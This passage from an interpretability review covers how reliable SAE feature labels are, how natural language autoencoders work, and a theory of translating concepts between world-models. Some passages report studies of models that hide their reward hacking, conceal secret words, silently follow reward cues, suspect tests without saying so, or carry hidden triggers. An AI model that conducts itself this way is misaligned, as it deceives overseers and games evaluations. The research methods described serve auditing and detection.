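The scores were bad at catching these failures. A procedure that relied on them alone classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. Some failures could also be found only by comparing features. One feature was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Both had accurate labels, but an expert who compared them noticed that the first covered every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary division. Someone who used the first feature to find all "sta" words would miss a very common one.

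Even imperfect labels can be useful. Jiang and colleagues used theirs to compare large collections of text, and found among other things that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Finding such differences this way cost between an eighth and a half as much as asking a language model to compare the texts directly. They first had to relabel the 200 most relevant features, because some of the original labels were bad. Sorting documents also demands less of a label than reading a world-model does, because the label only has to describe the text, not what the feature represents inside the network.

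### Labels from weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out a feature's role from the network's weights, without using any passages. They multiply the feature's direction by the vectors for the output words to find which words it promotes. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The same calculation for feature 4417 should rank the closing quotation mark first. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already added such words in 2025 to the evidence a language model uses to write a label.

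Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promoted a clear cluster of words, although the exact share depends on their thresholds. They switched some of these features off, and in 88% to 100% of comparisons this changed the predicted word's score more than switching off a similar feature without a clear cluster did. Other features direct the next layer's attention, influencing which earlier words it takes information from. Switching off a feature that controls what a word looks for typically changed the attention at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable feature did. A good label for such a feature would have to describe where it sends information, which a list of similar passages doesn't reveal.

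The causal tests give better evidence than a correlation would, but they cover only a feature's direct effects on output words and on the next layer. A feature that affects the output through a long chain of later computation would have no obvious label on either measure.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label features from their directions. They added a feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it processed a fixed prompt, and trained its later layers to produce the label. After training on 48,000 features with good labels from Neuronpedia, the model produced labels that agreed with the existing ones for 52% of new features in one test set, 56% in a second and 81% in a third. Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation in words, rather than a single feature.

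A new label can agree with the existing one and still be wrong, because the existing labels came from passages and have all the problems of that method. For a feature whose strongest activation was always on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new one was "forever". This disagreement favours the new method. But a model trained on 48,000 labels may also learn their typical mistakes.

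### Do the same features come back?

A label is of limited use if the feature exists only because of the SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets those weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

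Later results vary widely with the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70m, a small model. They counted a feature as stable if both of the other SAEs had a direction within about 45 degrees of it, which almost never happens by chance in 512 dimensions. The share of stable features was 64% when each SAE could use 64 features at a time, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. All three runs received the data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match.

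Stable features were active on nearly the same words in each run, so each seems to be the same unit across runs. Researchers can also guess which features are stable after training only one SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a simple formula using six measurements from that run picks out the stable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor is how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours recur more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected.

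*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time, but few features were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their labels tended to be about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

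Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. The SAEs represented that region using different axes, much as one network can count apples and pears while another counts their total and the difference between them. A label for one of these axes therefore describes how one run happened to represent the region. It might be better to label the region as a whole, although there is no obvious way to describe a region with dozens of dimensions in a few words.

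SAEs also leave something out. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the average activation)

Explained variance is 0 for a reconstruction no better than guessing the average and 1 for an exact one. The fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) of Korznikov and colleagues reached 0.85, so its features did not capture the remaining 15% of the variance, and labelling them could not describe it.

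An SAE with a high FVE can still miss most features. In another experiment, the same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some present in one sample out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. Four kinds of SAE each reached an FVE of 0.71. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best one found 43%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can reach a low loss without representing them. That is worrying if the concepts people most want to find, such as a plan for a rare emergency, are also rare in the data.

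### Ten million entries

Even good labels might come too slowly. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes grants that people could perhaps understand any given entry in a huge world-model if they had enough time. He then asks what they would do about millions of entries, a model that keeps changing as it runs, and competitors who don't stop to look. (He also doubts that every entry has an explanation, which is a separate problem.)

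His example had 10 million nodes. Labelling them at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours. The experts in *DECODE* averaged between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes, so a minute is realistic for a quick judgement by someone who has all the evidence ready. At those experts' rate of $70 an hour, the whole job would cost around $11.7 million, and a thousand people could finish it in a month. That is expensive but possible for a company that can afford to train such a system. Labelling the billion links between the nodes at the same speed would take more than 8,000 working years, but a link hardly needs its own label once the nodes at both ends have one.

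Automated labelling is far cheaper. If each passage has 30 tokens, and each feature needs 20 passages for the label and 100 for the score, the total is about 4,000 tokens per feature, including instructions. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost a fifth of a cent per feature, or $20,000 for 10 million features. Collecting the passages and training the SAE cost extra, but Korznikov and colleagues needed only about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE. Using several labelling models and more tests might multiply the total cost by ten, but it would still be small.

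So labels can be produced for this many entries without much difficulty, but trusting them is much harder. If only half the labels were good, as *DECODE* found, 5 million of the 10 million nodes would have a bad label or no clear meaning, and a plan that refers to 3,000 typical nodes would include about 1,500 of these. Even if 99% of the labels were right, 100,000 would be wrong, and people checking for a catastrophe would need to know which. Labelling is cheap, but the labels still need causal tests or expert checks, which cost much more per feature.

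### A model that keeps changing

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning while it works. If it changed five entries in its world-model every second, it would change 432,000 a day. Relabelling them by hand at a minute each would take 900 people working eight-hour days. Automated labelling at a fifth of a cent each would cost about $860 a day.

Deciding what needs a new label is harder. An entry can keep its place while its meaning drifts, and a new SAE trained every night might divide the same activations differently. Sweeney found, however, that entries mostly keep their place among models with the same base model, and researchers could start each new SAE from the previous one. The reader that Meng and colleagues trained also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, and it needs no new collection of passages. But all these experiments used models that had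 stopped learning. A reader built from a changing network might need retraining, and none of these studies tested how quickly labels go out of date.

Byrnes still worries that a developer who keeps pausing the system to inspect it will lose to "the more careless firm down the block". The developer could avoid pauses by analysing a copy of the model while the original runs. But if the analysis took an hour, the labels would be 18,000 edits behind when it finished. That may be acceptable for slow changes in general knowledge, but not for a plan that the system forms and carries out within the hour.

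Faster labelling means that being cautious takes less time, but competitors may still choose not to be. This objection is about incentives, so it would remain even if every label were perfect. Byrnes supports interpretability research and thinks it could be part of a safety plan. He disputes the belief that labelling is tractable and that there is therefore nothing to worry about.

### Reading the whole model at once

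All these estimates assume that someone has to label the entries one at a time. Ruthenis disputes this in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay that predates *Research Agenda*. The essay claims that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit its world-model, even if they couldn't read its plans or values. They could then specify a goal in terms of the things they care about, instead of easily measured stand-ins.

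Ruthenis argues that such a model would have a consistent internal format. A planner can't know in advance which facts will matter, so it needs access to every concept. Other parts of the system need access too, and they can only work together if they can all use the same format. Researchers who worked out this format could read everything stored in it, instead of deciphering each entry separately. An advanced system would also need ways to add a concept, merge two or look up everything connected to one, and researchers could use those operations themselves.

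Ruthenis admits that the evidence from existing language models counts against a unified world-model. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there. But it didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome, which it should have done if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place. Similarly, an edit to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular cheeses. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have failed to recognise the unified model and partly because it appears only in more capable systems. That may be so, but the second explanation makes the argument hard to test before such systems exist.

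A common format would also not be enough by itself to label the concepts. Researchers already know that many features are directions, but they still have to find out what each direction represents.

*SAEVerbalizer* offers a partial test of whether features share a format, although Meng and colleagues did not design it as one. If features do share a format, a model trained to describe some of them should be able to describe the rest. Before training, Gemma's descriptions agreed with the existing labels for at most 2.5% of features in any test set. Training on only 1,500 labelled examples raised agreement to between 36% and 74%. When the researchers added two directions together, the trained model's description often combined their meanings. For example, "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" became "love of coffee". This fits Ruthenis's picture reasonably well, since the later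 layers of a network have to be able to use whatever the earlier ones produce.

It seems that either the format is only partly shared or the reader can only partly learn it. Using 32 times as many examples raised agreement only to between 52% and 81%. With 12,000 examples, agreement on the broadest test set was 48% for features from layer 16 but 25% for those from layer 53, where fewer layers remain to read them. Meng and colleagues also tested mainly on features that already had a clear label, so it is unclear whether the reader would work on a concept that nobody has named.

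## Can a model's internal states be put directly into plain language?

A model's internal states can be partly translated into plain language. The most ambitious tool for this is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses one language model to turn an activation into a short English text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Its descriptions are usually right about the general subject but often wrong about the details. An NLA needs no existing labels, unlike the reader that Meng and colleagues trained on thousands of them, so it could in principle describe something that nobody has named.

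### Asking questions about activations

Earlier methods relied on questions with known answers. In LatentQA, researchers take a conversation that contains a known instruction, such as one to bring up quantum mechanics, and record activations from a later part of it. They then train a language model to answer questions about those activations, using the instruction to determine the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and in *Activation Oracles* they trained them on a wider mix of tasks. The oracles could report information that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) had put into a model, even when the input didn't mention it. For example, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to play Taboo, which gives hints about a secret word but never states it. An oracle can recover the word from the model's activations.

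These oracles are hard to rely on. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they confidently invented details when pressed. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", where the oracle infers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to discourage this, with modest gains.

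Questions also have the drawback that someone has to think of them. If a model replies to an English message in Russian, few investigators would think to ask whether it represented the user as a Russian speaker, and an oracle asked this could simply guess "yes".

### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes the need for questions. The method starts with a target model, whose weights stay fixed, and two copies of it.

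One copy becomes the verbalizer. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation at one position in the prompt, where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then generates text in the usual way. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

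If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as an FVE, the metric also used for sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation gave a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gave 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target also produces nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers give both copies a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually gives an FVE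 of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude receives only the passage, so its lists are guesses about what the activation represents.

After that, the two copies train together. The reconstructor learns by regression, with small adjustments that bring its guesses closer to the real activations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, because choosing words is a discrete step and the usual adjustments can't be calculated through it. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the middle two about as probable as before.

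A penalty keeps the text readable. Leaving out some scaling, each description gets the score

−‖h − AR(z)‖² − β × log(P_now(z) / P_start(z))

where P_now is the probability that the verbalizer currently gives the description, P_start is the probability it would have given it just after the warm start, and β is a constant. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Strings of symbols that only the reconstructor can decode would have been very improbable after the warm start, so they cost a lot. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs did collapse into garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

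Training raised the FVE of NLAs on three Claude models to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description can be around 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* but was more pessimistic about it, finding that the descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good accounts of the activation.

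### What the descriptions have revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's descriptions already mentioned a rabbit.

To test this, the researchers edited a description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped ending lines with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in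 a house of a cat".

Descriptions also helped to explain a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers began to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the faulty data existed whether or not the NLA was accurate.

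The NLA's descriptions also suggested that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its own grading and to hide this. Agents with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

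Sometimes an NLA makes information more usable than it was in the original text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so only the smaller model had trouble using this information in its answers.

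NLAs may also keep working as a model changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models without retraining the NLAs, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of Taboo models and described the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried a verbalizer on directions from a sparse autoencoder and got passable labels for some of them, but they caution that the trial was informal and they don't know why it worked.

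### How often are the descriptions right?

Claims about the input are easy to check against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the Opus 4.6 NLA, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
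| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named a real Joseon chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by other means.

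Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, since nobody has an independent record of it. Researchers have tried NLAs for open models on competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer without writing out any working. Some descriptions mentioned a suitable method or an intermediate result, but few gave a coherent line of reasoning. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might guess the problem and the answer from the activation and then make up the steps between them, a worry Chalnev shared.

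Training longer doesn't solve this. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, and it rose as reconstruction improved in three open models studied in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). Rewarding accuracy directly can help. When Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vaguer. Applying the same reward only in the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness.

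### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start matters a great deal. In August 2026, researchers retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after tampering with the warm-start texts that Claude wrote.

In the mildest version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every text. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 of the 780 rounds. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, so that it would be harder to separate from the useful content. After 100 rounds, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. This is probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor wasted space.

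In the harshest version, they told Claude to write false statements related to the passage. The NLA trained from this start reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal start. But only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Reinforcement learning had raised its share of plausible claims slightly, from 0.08%, and lowered the normal one's from 21%.

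The researchers proposed two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments carry most of the information. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's texts, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims are systematically false. If a verbalizer always wrote "cats" for passages about dogs and "horses" for passages about cats, a reconstructor could learn to reverse the substitution.

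The experiment shows that a high FVE is compatible with almost any level of accuracy, and that content from the warm start can persist when the reconstructor can use it. It doesn't show that descriptions of large models are mostly false, because it used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in the standard recipe. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims are far more accurate, even though its FVE is only 0.61, but the two studies used different judges, so the exact percentages aren't comparable.

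This is a particular problem for concepts that have no name. The verbalizer learns how to describe things from Claude's guesses, which use ordinary human terms. If an activation represents something unfamiliar, a familiar but wrong description that the reconstructor can use may score as well as an attempt to describe the concept accurately.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this weakness into a general objection. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what it does. Suppose a description first links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone deleted the second clause, or replaced it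 with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the change in wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether either claim was true.

Chalnev's results fit this well. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

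Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that one would expect this pattern if the score rewards closeness to the right region of the activation space rather than truth, since true claims tend to be the closest. Both trends were noisy. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test did not cover claims about what a state does.

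The editing experiments are the best reply to the objection. The rhyme edit is the weaker evidence, because a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". In another experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't name the odd numbers the model produced, so making the edited word more likely can't be the whole explanation.

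Šekrst and Geld reply that the only test here was the steering, and that the reconstruction score contributed nothing. They also think the model might respond to the added vector as it would to a new sentence in its instructions. In that case, the edit would show that the vector carries the meaning "even numbers are penalised", but not that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

They are right about the score, but the interventions establish more than identification. They show that the reconstructor maps words to directions that have roughly the expected effect on the target model. It is harder to tell whether the original activation had the role described, since adding a strong new signal can change behaviour whatever was there before. A better test is to replace the activation entirely with one rebuilt from the edited description. This failed to change the rhyme in Opus 4.6,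 but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. In the Haiku case, at least, the activation seems to have had the role described.

Interventions also need good controls. In the mathematics experiments, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. It answered 561, and the description suggested that it was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime". The number 561 is the smallest of one well-known kind of pseudoprime, which would explain the mistake. Editing the description to state the right task and steering with the difference changed the answer to 6, which is correct. But among 65 problems where such a correction seemed feasible, a problem's own edit fixed 11 answers, barely more than the 10 fixed by an edit borrowed from another random problem. A corrected answer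 therefore does little to confirm the description. The reward experiment used a random vector for comparison, but an edit from an unrelated description would have been a tougher control.

The objection is strongest for the claim that Claude suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and compared tests with real use. The NLA's measure changed as they predicted each time, which shows that it tracks something real. However, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. One could try to separate suspicion from apparent artificiality with a natural-looking conversation in which the user credibly says it is a test, which should raise suspicion without making the prompt look artificial.

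Šekrst and Geld want to keep NLAs as a source of hypotheses and propose a routine check. An investigator edits the characterising clause and measures how much the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, the investigator steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behaviour with what the clause predicts. Only this second step bears on whether the description is faithful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a measure similar to the first step. It flips a single claim and defines the claim's "grounding" as the resulting drop in reconstruction quality.

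### What is in the unexplained variance?

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Variance doesn't measure importance, so the unexplained share doesn't show how much of the model's thinking can't be translated. The explained share isn't all insight into the model's thinking either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA given the activations from 12 neighbouring positions reached about 0.8.

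Some of the gap is a failure of the method. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B multiplication problems with two-digit answers and took activations from just before the model answered. A simple probe recovered the first digit every time, but the digit appeared in only 52% of the descriptions. Another probe identified a text's language with 99.5% accuracy, but guesses based on the descriptions were no better than chance until Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data, which raised accuracy to 78.5%. English has words for digits and languages, so translation can't have been the obstacle.

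Bazzani and Mossing found signs of a related failure. After the first 100 rounds of training, their NLAs became worse at revealing the period of a book or a method for solving a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that such information does little to help reconstruction, so other content displaces it. For other information, such as secret words, performance was still rising late in training, which suggests that the verbalizer hadn't finished learning to report it. They also warn that information may be missing from a description because it was never in the activation.

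Another part of the gap may be detail too fine for a short text. Suppose an activation had 4,000 independent entries that all varied equally, each following a bell curve. By a standard result in information theory, halving the squared error would take at least half a bit per entry, or 2,000 bits in total. If an English token carries about four bits, that is another 500 tokens, which would double the length of the longest descriptions. Raising the FVE from 0.8 to 0.9 would take that many extra tokens, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would take the same number again. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the first part of the variance takes fewer tokens to describe than in this example, and the last part takes relatively more. The missing detail would be no more mysterious than what a paragraph leaves out when it describes a photograph.

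The remaining possibility is that some content can't be put into words, or at least not by the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability tools can detect it. This example shows a limit on what a model can report about itself rather than on what language can express, because people can usually state the trigger once they have found it.

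An experiment could tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would first replace activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the model's predictions worsen, since a remainder that doesn't affect behaviour hardly needs translating. They would then train several versions of the NLA on the part that does affect it. One version would write much longer descriptions. Another would keep the same length but be rewarded specifically for recovering the remainder. A third would replace English with an arbitrary code that carries the same number of bits, with no penalty for being unreadable.

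| What the remainder contains | Longer descriptions | More training on the remainder | Arbitrary code of equal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail too fine for a short text | Recover much more | Little gain | Little gain |
| Describable content that the method missed | Little gain | Recovers much more | May recover more |
| Content that existing words can't convey | Little gain | Little gain | Recovers much more |

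The last row would be the hardest to establish, because disappointing results from extra training could always mean that the training wasn't good enough. Researchers could reduce this doubt by planting concepts in a model beforehand, some with a short English definition and others without one, and checking that the experiment sorts them correctly. They would also have to give the improved descriptions to people, or to a model that took no part in the training, and test whether these readers could predict the target model's behaviour. This test is needed because the verbalizer and reconstructor might succeed by using English words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have found little sign of that so far, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

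## When is translation between two world-models guaranteed?

Translation is guaranteed for one kind of concept, roughly any that you could work out separately from each of two different parts of the world. Accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee it, because two world-models can make exactly the same predictions even though neither contains the other's variables. The guarantee gives more support to the claim that human concepts can be found inside a machine than to the claim that people can express the machine's concepts.

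### Gavagai

The classic example is in the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as". Translating it as "part of the same animal as" would keep the "rabbit parts" reading consistent with the answers. Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still be incompatible with one another.

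Quine made the related point that two scientific theories can have the same observable consequences but posit different things to explain them. The picture-drawing programs that used either hue and size or two mixtures of them were a small example. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this second version of the problem in *Natural Latents* and ask when a concept in one model must also be recoverable from another.

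Anyone who studies a neural network has more evidence than Quine's linguist, because they can look inside it and edit what they find, but they still have to interpret it. The problem may be less severe in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that people tend to group things in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a machine would.

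### Matching two models by structure

One approach matches the states of two models by how they behave, ignoring their names. De Blanc (2011) developed it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for an agent that replaces its ontology and must then work out what its old goal means in the new one. The goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer basic objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

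De Blanc's models each have a finite list of hidden states. The agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the new state produces a sensor reading. To compare an old model with a new one, he looks for two maps. The first, φ, turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and the second, ψ, goes the other way. If the maps are good, one model can simulate the other. You could translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back, and the answer should match the new model's own prediction:

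ψT₀φ ≈ T₁

T₀ and T₁ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the old and new models. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same sensor readings. A program adds up the mismatches and adjusts the maps to reduce the total.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. This was the best map found in ten runs:

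| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the new one, so the goal carries over. The translation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent starts at place 2 and moves right, the new model puts it at place 3. Going through the old model instead gives place 4 with a probability of 72% and place 3 with a probability of 28%, because the old corridor has one place too few.

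The method requires the two models to share actions and sensor readings, though not names for their states. Without shared actions and readings, a map that swapped left and right would fit just as well, and the agent might go to the wrong end. The map also grows quickly with the number of variables. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, so a map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large ontologies. The method always returns the best map it can find, so we can't use it to learn in advance whether a good one exists.

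### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell instead look for conditions under which a good translation must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from different places or times. For any pair of results, both models give the same probability. Each agent also has a latent variable that explains why the two observations are related. Alice's variable, Λᴬ, may be completely different from Bob's, Λᴮ.

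A latent variable explains the relation if the observations are independent once you know its value. This condition is called mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, rolls of a loaded die are related if you don't know how it is loaded, because many early sixes are a reason to expect more later. Once you know exactly how the die is loaded, the early rolls no longer help you predict the later ones.

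The second condition is redundancy, which means that each observation alone is enough to determine the latent variable:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ when you know X. Not knowing how a fair coin landed is one bit of uncertainty. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because you can tell the colour from any one patch.

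A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's variable is natural, then Bob's must determine it, whatever Bob's variable is, as long as it satisfies mediation:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0

The proof uses the fact that Alice can calculate her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two results are independent too. Two independent results that always agree must be constant, so each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

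Natural latents are also the only variables satisfying mediation that have this guarantee. Bob could use a very uninformative explanation, such as a copy of X₁. This satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

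The guarantee holds in one direction. Bob's variable determines Alice's, but it may contain much more, so Alice's needn't determine Bob's. Each determines the other only if both are natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, the theorem shows that the machine's variable contains the person's concept. It shows that the person's variables contain the machine's concept only if the machine's concept is natural.

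### Thermometers

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem would be of little use if it didn't allow for error. Suppose that Bob's variable misses exact mediation by ε_med bits and that each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

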